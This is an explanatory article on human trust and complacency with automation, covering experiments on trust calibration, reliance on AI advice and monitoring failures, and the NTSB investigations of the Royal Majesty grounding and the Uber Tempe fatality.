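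trust now = 0.6 × previous trust + 0.4 × output − 2 if there was a fault

The operator in this invented example starts with a trust of 8 in the pump's automatic control and rates her confidence in running the pump by hand at 6.5. She uses automatic or manual control, depending on which she rates higher.

| Trial | Pump | Output | Trust afterwards | Choice for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
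| 1 | Works | 8 | 8.0 | Automatic |
| 2 | Fails | 6 | 5.2 | Manual |
| 3 | Works | 8 | 6.3 | Manual |
| 4 | Works | 8 | 7.0 | Automatic |
| 5 | Works | 8 | 7.4 | Automatic |
| 6 | Works | 8 | 7.6 | Automatic |

One fault lowers her trust by 2.8 points. The next good trial restores only 1.1 points, and after four good trials her trust is still below 8, although the pump has been working normally since trial 3. If she had judged each trial by itself, her trust would have returned to 8 at once.

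Trust is also slow to fall. If a pump has been excellent for months and begins to drift, the operator will keep her good opinion of it for a while, so she may trust it too much when the trouble starts and too little after the repair.

The simplified equation does not account for at least one finding, that Lee and Moray's operators regained some trust during a continuing fault. With a fault on every trial, the equation would subtract two points each time, so trust would keep falling to a low level and stay there.

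### From trust to the choice of control

The rule in the last column comes from the second half of Lee and Moray's work. People tend to use automatic control when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and manual control when they trust themselves more. The same trust rating can therefore lead to opposite behaviour. A trainee who rates her own skill at 4 would leave the pump on automatic even when her trust in the controller is down to 5.2, while a veteran who rates his at 8.5 would have used manual control from the start.

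In the second experiment of John Lee's dissertation, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards automatic or manual control accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. In a third experiment, the same model described people's behaviour under different faults.

These figures are high for research on human behaviour, but they don't reflect trust alone. They also include the individual biases, which matched people's general attitudes to automation. Some of the model's explanatory power therefore comes from whether people like automatic control, regardless of what the pump has just done.

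The operators also switched much less readily than the woman in the example. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) report in *A Framework of Automation Use* that Lee and Moray's participants rarely changed their choice of control within a session, even after a failure. This may have been sensible because, by the same account, the faults occurred whether a subsystem was under automatic or manual control, so switching to manual would not have avoided them. An operator in such a plant can lose trust in the pump and still have good reason to keep it on automatic.

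### What a replication found

Muir and Moray reported a strong correlation between trust and use. Operators used the automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. Jieun Lee found a much weaker correlation in her replication. She recruited 12 male students in Japan and excluded three who let the vat run empty. Among the other nine, trust in the pump and time spent on automatic control had a correlation of 0.31, so differences in trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use.

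Three of the nine people ran the pump only by hand and three only on automatic, so six never switched control as their trust changed. The correlation is also less precise than one based on 324 independent ratings would be, because all the ratings came from these nine people.

The faults had less effect on trust than in the original study. A display with a varying error lowered average trust to 75 out of 100, from 83 with an accurate display, but errors in the pump's control made no statistically significant difference to overall trust. Her students also used automatic control 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.67 percent for Muir and Moray's. She suggests that people had become more used to automation since the 1980s, or that her students found manual control difficult and lacked the confidence to use it.

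FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the replication's outcome as "failed". That label mainly concerns the original study's account of how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The replication did find the link between trust and use, in the same direction but smaller.

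### Does trust fall too far after an error?

Trust can fall faster than it rises without being irrational, since someone who simply tracked an aid's success rate would show the same pattern. If the aid has been right nine times out of ten, another success raises its rate from 90 to 91 percent, while another failure lowers it to 82 percent. The failure changes the estimate more because failures of a good system are rare and so carry more information.

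Yang and colleagues found that an aid's mistake reduced people's trust more when their own final answer was wrong than when it was right. This is harder to defend, because the aid had made the same mistake in both cases and someone tracking the aid's accuracy would have lowered their trust equally. The researchers showed 75 people a series of pictures and then asked them, 40 times, which of two images they had seen before. Each person chose an image, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust. As expected, the aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did.

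Experiments with AI suggest that people can also change their minds too slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. People revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. They also carried their opinions over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next 3 to 4 points higher, although good grammar checking is little evidence of how well an AI plans a trip.

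The same experiment was a modern test of Lee and Moray's rule. Whether people accepted the AI's output depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was. Self-confidence had a smaller effect. Among people who thought the AI was equally accurate, those with more self-confidence relied on it less.

### Spotting soldiers: errors and explanations

In research by Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues, trust clearly fell below what the aid's performance justified. In the task their 2001 report describes, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" also indicated whether a soldier was present. The students understood it to be a program that scanned each picture for signs of a person.

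In one set of experiments, the students answered first and saw the detector's verdict afterwards. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Some had first learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Even among those who knew that the detector had done far better, 81 percent chose their own answers. This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it reduced the students' earnings.

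Distrust only partly explains the choice. In one of these experiments, 23 percent of participants justified it by writing that they trusted the detector less than themselves, so most had other reasons.

In a separate experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they answered. They made errors on 27 percent of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13 percent of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was now the larger problem and attributed the reversal to the timing of the advice. Timing may well matter, but the measures also differed, since this experiment recorded an answer for each slide, while in the other participants made a single bet on the whole record.

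Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, used the same kind of slides in three studies of how errors affect trust. Students at first considered the aid reliable and trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Those who were told why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more.

The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid's performance did not warrant them. Someone who learns that a contrast detector can mistake a shadow for a soldier has a reason to excuse the error and may expect to recognise the next one. But they still don't know how often it makes this mistake. In Lee and See's terms, they have learned about the aid's process but not its performance. A supplier can therefore regain customers' trust by explaining a failure well, even if it hasn't fixed the fault.

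### Recent tests of the link between trust and reliance

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked trust and reliance from one decision to the next. Sixty people without specialist training answered science questions, and 20 doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. Each worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Like Schemmer and colleagues, Srinivasan and Thomason analysed only the problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. They compared each decision with the trust rating given just before it.

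Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Both kinds of mistake changed with trust as Lee and See would expect.

The level of trust correlated very highly, at 0.80 to 0.95, with how often people switched to the AI's answer. But Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between decisions, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.31 from individual runs of the pasteurisation plant. They describe the average tendency well but poorly predict what one doctor will do with the next patient. Even doctors with high trust rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses, and doctors whose trust was not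 low still rejected two-fifths of the correct ones. The doctors also reported their own trust, so the comparison can't show that trust caused the difference.

The same researchers tried to correct trust that was too low or too high. When a person's trust rating was 4 or less, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. At these moments, people rejected 13 to 31 percent fewer correct answers than people who received no explanations. When the rating was above 8, the AI gave reasons it might be wrong, and people accepted 10 to 23 percent fewer wrong answers. Making very trusting people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance. A ten-second message falsely claiming that the AI was thinking did not help people with low trust.

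Explanations worked less well when everyone received them all the time, and in the diagnosis task, constant supporting explanations made final decisions worse. The soldier studies similarly found that explanations raised reliance on good and bad aids alike. Explanations are more likely to help people who would otherwise dismiss the system too quickly.

This method would be hard to use in a workplace. It needs a new trust rating after every decision, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which a doctor may not learn for months.

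*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI catches a person's mistake. In the study, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course choice. An AI tool then flagged it or, in versions without AI, the adviser found it later in a rule book. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

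Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the adviser again. But those who had seen the AI catch the mistake did not trust the AI significantly more than those who had seen the AI when there was no mistake to correct.

This suggests that when an organisation adds an AI check to its experts' work, customers may remember the expert's mistake and give the check little credit. But the study is weak evidence about reliance. Each person went through one short simulation and never had to decide whether to follow the AI, which was always right. Participants rated their willingness to return to the adviser on a seven-point scale. The group that saw an AI was also small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

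### When lower trust is the right response

Trust is degraded only when it falls below what the automation's performance justifies, though a fall in trust is often reported as damage in itself. If a pump that used to be exact starts delivering 10 percent too much, an operator whose trust drops from 8 to 5 may simply have noticed the fault. A manager who reassures her back up to 8 without repairing the pump has made her judgement worse. Her trust would be degraded if, for example, it stayed at 5 long after a proper repair.

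Ratings alone can't show whether a loss of trust is reasonable or excessive, because nobody knows what reliability a trust rating of 5 out of 10 corresponds to. Muir and Moray's operators lost trust over errors that did no harm to the plant's output. Some of that loss was reasonable, because a pump error that is harmless now may do harm when the flow changes, though the loss looks excessive if only output matters. The coupon bet is much clearer, because students who knew both error counts chose the record with more errors.

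Whether rejecting an automated system's advice counts as disuse also depends on the operator's own ability. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors were right 74 percent of the time without help, and the AI was right 71 percent of the time. It was reasonable for a doctor to prefer her own diagnosis often, although she would still have gained by recognising the cases in which the AI was more likely to be right. The same habit would be disuse if the AI were right 95 percent of the time.

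In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray found the same relationship. This is one clear benefit of lower trust, because an operator who has become slightly wary of a pump after a fault is better placed to notice the next one. But checking that pump takes her attention away from the heater and the other pump, with no benefit if the first pump is sound.

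## Missed failures in a flight simulator: the 1993 monitoring experiment

People have little reason to be wary of automation that nearly always works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch an automated monitor's failures while doing other tasks. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The researchers called the results the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

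### Three tasks and one helper

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the method in detail for 24 adults. Each had three tasks on the same screen:

- *Tracking*: use a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the middle of a window.
- *Fuel management*: keep two main tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks, although a pump occasionally cut out for a minute.
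- *Engine monitoring*: watch four temperature and pressure gauges, and press a key when a pointer moves away from its normal position.

Participants always did the first two tasks by hand, while automation handled most of the third. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key. After that, the program reset the gauge without alerting the participant.

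Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving the rest for the operator to catch. Half the participants had constant reliability, either high or low. For the other half, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

The researchers told everyone to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the monitoring was automated. They also told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and catch what it missed.

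### What the operators missed

In the 1992 report, participants whose automation varied in reliability caught more than 80 percent of its failures after the fourth block, while those whose automation had constant reliability kept catching few. For the 1993 experiment, researchers usually cite average detection rates of 82 percent with variable reliability and 33 percent with constant reliability. The difference was substantial after about 20 minutes.

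In both conditions, the automation caught an average of 11.5 of the 16 malfunctions in a block. If the operators caught 82 percent of the remaining 4.5, they and the automation together caught about 15. If the operators caught 33 percent, the combined total was about 13.

The level of reliability made surprisingly little difference. When reliability was constant, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block did not catch a significantly larger share of them than people whose automation missed two. Each of these subgroups had only about six people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, people did strikingly badly with automation that failed almost half the time.

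The researchers had expected consistency to matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device goes on behaving in the same way. The design of the task may have strengthened the effect, because operators got no sign when they missed a failure. Someone who noticed only a third of the low-reliability automation's failures would have seen nine successes and about two failures in a block, and might have guessed that it was right 80 percent of the time, when the true figure was 56 percent.

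For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so operators had to detect every malfunction themselves. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved, but they still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group. Both groups had done similarly well when they monitored the gauges by hand during practice.

The 1993 paper also includes a control experiment in which monitoring was the only task. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people could monitor an automated system well for half an hour if they had nothing else to do.

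The experiment measured how many automation failures the operators caught, but not how many failures they would have added if they could also override correct actions. Their keys were locked while the automation was correcting a fault, so they could not interfere with it.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explained such results in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. People have limited attention and must divide it among their tasks. A tracking target drifts off as soon as the operator looks away, while automated gauges usually need no action. As operators get used to this, they shift attention from the gauges to the manual tasks, and they may not be looking at the gauges when the automation fails. Under this explanation, complacency requires both automation that seems reliable and other tasks that compete for attention, so it should disappear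 when monitoring is the only task, as it did in 1993.

Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the idea that the tasks compete. People tracked the target more accurately when the researchers automated monitoring or fuel management, and they monitored better when the researchers automated tracking or fuel management.

The main experiment gives less support to the idea that people whose automation had constant reliability moved attention from the gauges to tracking and fuel. If they had, they should have done better at those tasks than people whose automation had variable reliability, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Perhaps a few extra glances at the gauges took too little attention to measurably affect the tracking scores, or perhaps people did not put the freed attention to good use.

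Parasuraman and Manzey applied the same explanation to automation bias, since a person who follows a recommendation without checking it has also withheld attention. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two earlier studies in which people supervised a life-support system using an automated diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one study and 75 percent in the other. Most of them had not checked every reading that would have exposed the error. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more likely to skip these checks.

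In their own research, Manzey and colleagues found that people followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid for three reasons. Some made too few checks. Others saw readings that contradicted the aid but gave them too little weight. A third group called up the right readings but did not take them in, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. More frequent checking would help only the first group.

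### Would an ideal observer have done better?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such operators complacent. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that the term serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in poor design. They argued that a missed failure shows complacency only if the operator looked less often than an optimal observer would. An operator with three tasks sometimes has to look away from the gauges, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults.

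Suppose an operator glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises any visible fault at once. Each fault stays visible for ten seconds, so an operator who glances every ten seconds catches them all, while one who glances every 30 seconds catches a third. In this simple model, the two averages from 1993 would correspond to a glance about every 12 seconds with variable reliability and every 30 seconds with constant reliability.

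Looking every 10 seconds instead of every 30 takes 40 extra glances per block. With high-reliability automation, which has two failures per block, those glances catch about 1.3 more failures. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a failure compared with looking away from the tracking target for a moment, and the instructions didn't specify this. An operator who had been told to focus on the other tasks could reasonably decide against the extra glances.

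The missed failures are harder to excuse with the low-reliability automation. It leaves seven failures in a block, so the same 40 glances would catch 4.7 more. Operators with this automation had much more to gain from looking, yet they caught no larger a share of the failures. People with variable reliability had fewer failures to find on average but caught a far larger share, with no measurable loss in tracking or fuel management. Looking more often therefore seems to have done little harm to the other tasks, which suggests that people with constant reliability looked less than they should have. This is still an inference from what they detected, because people can also look at a fault without noticing it.

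A direct answer would need a record of how often people looked at each task, a stated penalty for each kind of error, and a calculation of the best way to divide attention given those penalties. Complacent operators would look at the automation less often than is optimal, and the gap should grow as they get used to the system. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts such a calculation for a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on the automation's reliability. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which gives some support to the complacency explanation. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which gives some support to the other side, and the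 paper concludes that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency as the cause.

Manzey and colleagues used a simpler standard, comparing the readings each participant checked with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. In the first of their experiments, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule with the help of an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading was hidden until a student clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four particular readings to confirm. The researchers found complacency, meaning that students checked too little to be sure of the diagnosis, whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also recommended a repair or carried out the repair itself. Because the students also had two other tasks, this doesn't show that full checking would have been the best use of their time.

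Glances alone are even weaker evidence outside the laboratory, because a driver who looks away more often may be taking a foolish risk or may have correctly judged that the road is empty. Some studies of partly automated cars found that drivers looked away from the road markedly more often, although Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier research as mixed.

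The practical side of Moray and Inagaki's objection holds up well. Telling the operators in the simulator to be more vigilant would not have changed the green light that stayed on during a failure or the instruction to concentrate on other tasks, both of which designers could change. Accidents of the same kind have happened outside the laboratory, including the grounding of a cruise ship and a fatal collision with a test car, covered below.

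### Bainbridge's leftover tasks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) predicted many of these problems ten years before the experiment. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they did not know how to automate. In a typical plant, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

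Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After months of watching a machine, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. If the process starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her own correction was clumsy. She also gets control only when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

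The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over within seconds has no time for this.

Bainbridge cites research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on attention research, argues more generally that perfect vigilance is impossible. The usual remedy is an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers require operators to write down readings in a log, but Bainbridge thought this was of little use because people can write down numbers without noticing them.

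The good results in the 1993 control experiment do not contradict her, because its sessions lasted only half an hour and even the more reliable automation failed about every five minutes. An operator watching for a fault that occurs once a year has a much harder job.

Some automation also hides signs of trouble. A controller that compensates for a fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did much the same in 1985.

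Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge a computer's decisions. Companies often install a computer because it can weigh more information, more quickly, than a person can. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge writes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If human judgment was inadequate for the decision, it is unclear why the operator's view should prevail.

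*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates one consequence, that supervisors must be skilled to know what to look for. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to intervene. A company that bought automation to save on skilled staff may therefore still have to invest heavily in training.

Her paper is mainly an argument, illustrated with a few studies and examples from industry, but many of its suggestions are practical. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where the process must continue, as in an aircraft in flight, operators could run it by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She advised against adding artificial computer failures to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Applying the 1993 result directly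 runs into the same difficulty, because nobody would want to buy automation that became worse every ten minutes, even though it would keep its operator watchful.

Regular spells of manual work look more promising. In the other 1992 experiment, people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one to the automation for ten minutes, and then took it back. Parasuraman and colleagues found that performance did not drop significantly when people returned to manual control. But ten minutes is too short to forget much. The evidence below of skill loss among doctors who work with AI for months is a better test.

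### The slow return to manual control

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem by automating a navigation task with an *expert system*, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions. They varied how much control the operator kept, then made the program fail. They were interested in *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what it implies.

People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people have to work out how the parts of a route fit together when they choose it themselves, but can follow a program's choice without doing so.

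In the flight simulator, Parasuraman and colleagues measured whether people noticed that automation had failed, whereas Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people could act after a failure. An alarm would help people notice one, but they would still have to work out what was happening.

The experiment suggests that a middle level of automation might give people most of the help while keeping them involved. A follow-up on a different control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicated this. Higher levels of automation generally went with better routine performance and situation awareness, but they had almost no consistent relationship with how well people recovered from a failure. They also went with higher workload, which most people buy automation to reduce.

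### The higher the tree, the harder the fall

Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results conflict. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 studies comparing different *degrees of automation*. An automated system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The degree of automation rises as the system takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage. A hospital monitor that sounds an alarm for an abnormal heartbeat has a low degree of automation. One that also diagnoses the cause has a higher degree, and one that also chooses and delivers a drug has a higher degree still.

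The researchers expected more automation to help while it works and do more damage when it fails. They call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying about tall trees falling harder. Many of the original papers did not report the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every step.

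| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported. The harm after a breakdown is less certain, since it appeared in five of the nine studies. The p-value of 0.03 for that harm comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have fallen just short of the usual threshold. The correlations use ranks, so they don't measure how large the harm was, and a one-second delay would count the same as a crash if both were statistically significant.

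The trade-off was much stronger in studies comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. In these studies, the average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers concluded that where taking over matters, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This advice is sensible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found. But the −0.90 figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six studies behind the comparison measured takeover after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

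### Does it hold in a real control room?

All but four of the 18 studies used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In some tests a valve failed to close.

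Operators with more automation did not handle these failures significantly worse, and their measured situation awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems. They had already set out their doubts in a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, on four studies that had disillusioned them with models of this kind.

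Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most serious is that the study examined the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation supporting the operator breaks down or gives bad advice, but in the nuclear study the valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. More help from a working system might well make a plant fault easier to manage. Similarly, a working satnav may help a driver get home after a puncture, but that doesn't show how the driver would manage if the satnav failed.

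The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the benefit that is supposed to come with the harm. It assessed situation awareness by whether operators knew which readings were important, but Wickens and colleagues point out that a person can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a real difference in how crews handled failures.

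Finally, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because performance had not changed, but Wickens and colleagues wanted to give them more weight. This is their weakest objection, because people's ratings of automation are often a poor guide to how they perform with it. Still, professional operators may have noticed something that the other measures did not detect.

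The reply shows that the nuclear study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this and call the question open. Johnson (2025) nevertheless cites the 2014 meta-analysis as showing clear trade-offs. A better test would use the same professional operators and simulator, have the procedure system recommend a wrong step, and compare the crews' performance with and without the error at each degree of automation.

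Even that might not satisfy the critics. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so researchers cannot deduce from laboratory results how people will perform in them. They would rather derive design principles from observing complex work. That would be slow, and observers might wait years to see a rare failure. A plant's own trainers could avoid the wait by making the automation in a simulator give wrong advice and seeing how many crews notice.

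## Two accidents under human supervision: the Royal Majesty and the Tempe test car

Some real accidents come close to the test that a plant's trainers could run, because the automation failed while qualified people were supervising it, and recorders tracked both the automation and the people. The NTSB investigated two of them in unusual detail. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for more than a day before it ran aground, and in 2018 a test car in Tempe killed a pedestrian less than six seconds after its sensors first detected her.

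### How the ship lost its position

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

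The autopilot steered along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The cable to the receiver's antenna ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members occasionally walked, and at some point it came away from its connector. Investigators could not establish why. According to an automatic log, the GPS signal failed at 12:52, returned briefly, and disappeared for good just before 13:12, little more than an hour into the voyage.

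The receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading since. This method doesn't account for sideways drift from wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship west-southwest, and the error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour over the next 33 hours.

### What the officers could see

The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. It also displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR", much smaller than the normal status information, on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The installer had not used its connection for a louder external alarm.

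The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers, who worked for another manufacturer, had not programmed it to check for that mark. They had assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank fields or stop transmitting. The map on the console therefore kept showing the ship on its route.

As a safeguard, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. After the cable came loose, both positions were dead-reckoning estimates based on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

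The officers had seen "SOL" and "DR" many times before, during short losses of signal that made the map jump and usually set off the loud alarm. The NTSB thought they had perhaps learned to pay the letters little attention, and that they were relying on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, to tell them when the GPS had failed. All the watch officers testified that they did not see the letters on this voyage.

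### Checks that could disagree

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The captain came to the bridge several times and compared the chart with the map on the console. The two matched because both used the receiver's faulty positions, so the comparison could catch a plotting error but not the receiver's failure.

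Several other sources could have contradicted the GPS:

- *Radio navigation.* The ship had a Loran-C receiver, which works out positions from radio stations on land. It gave the correct position at the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer said that at 17:00 and 18:00 he had found it within about a mile of the GPS. This is hard to believe, because at 18:45 he detected a buoy that was probably 15 miles from the one he expected. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems.
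- *Depth.* The officers normally set an alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. They had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At three metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.
- *Buoys.* The chief officer took the buoy on his radar for the one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, because it appeared when and where he expected it. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming this by eye. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He explained later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
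- *Lookouts.* From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report and did nothing.

He had also reduced the range of his radar from 12 miles to six. When the ship suddenly veered at about 22:20, the master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar at 12 miles and saw Nantucket, but it was too late to turn.

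Besides failing to look, the second officer gave good evidence from other people less weight than the map, just as some of Manzey's students gave contradictory readings less weight than their diagnostic aid. The master was in effect a second overseer, but he depended on the second officer's word and on the same GPS data.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was on a test route in Tempe, Arizona. The system steered, accelerated and braked, while an Uber employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 21:58 the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

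The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
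| 2.6 | 45 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | She is partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system registers an emergency and holds back its braking |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator starts to steer |

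The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the information that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

### Limits on the brakes

Uber worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there, so when an emergency called for harder braking than the system's limits allowed, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If the system could still avoid a collision within its limits, it then braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

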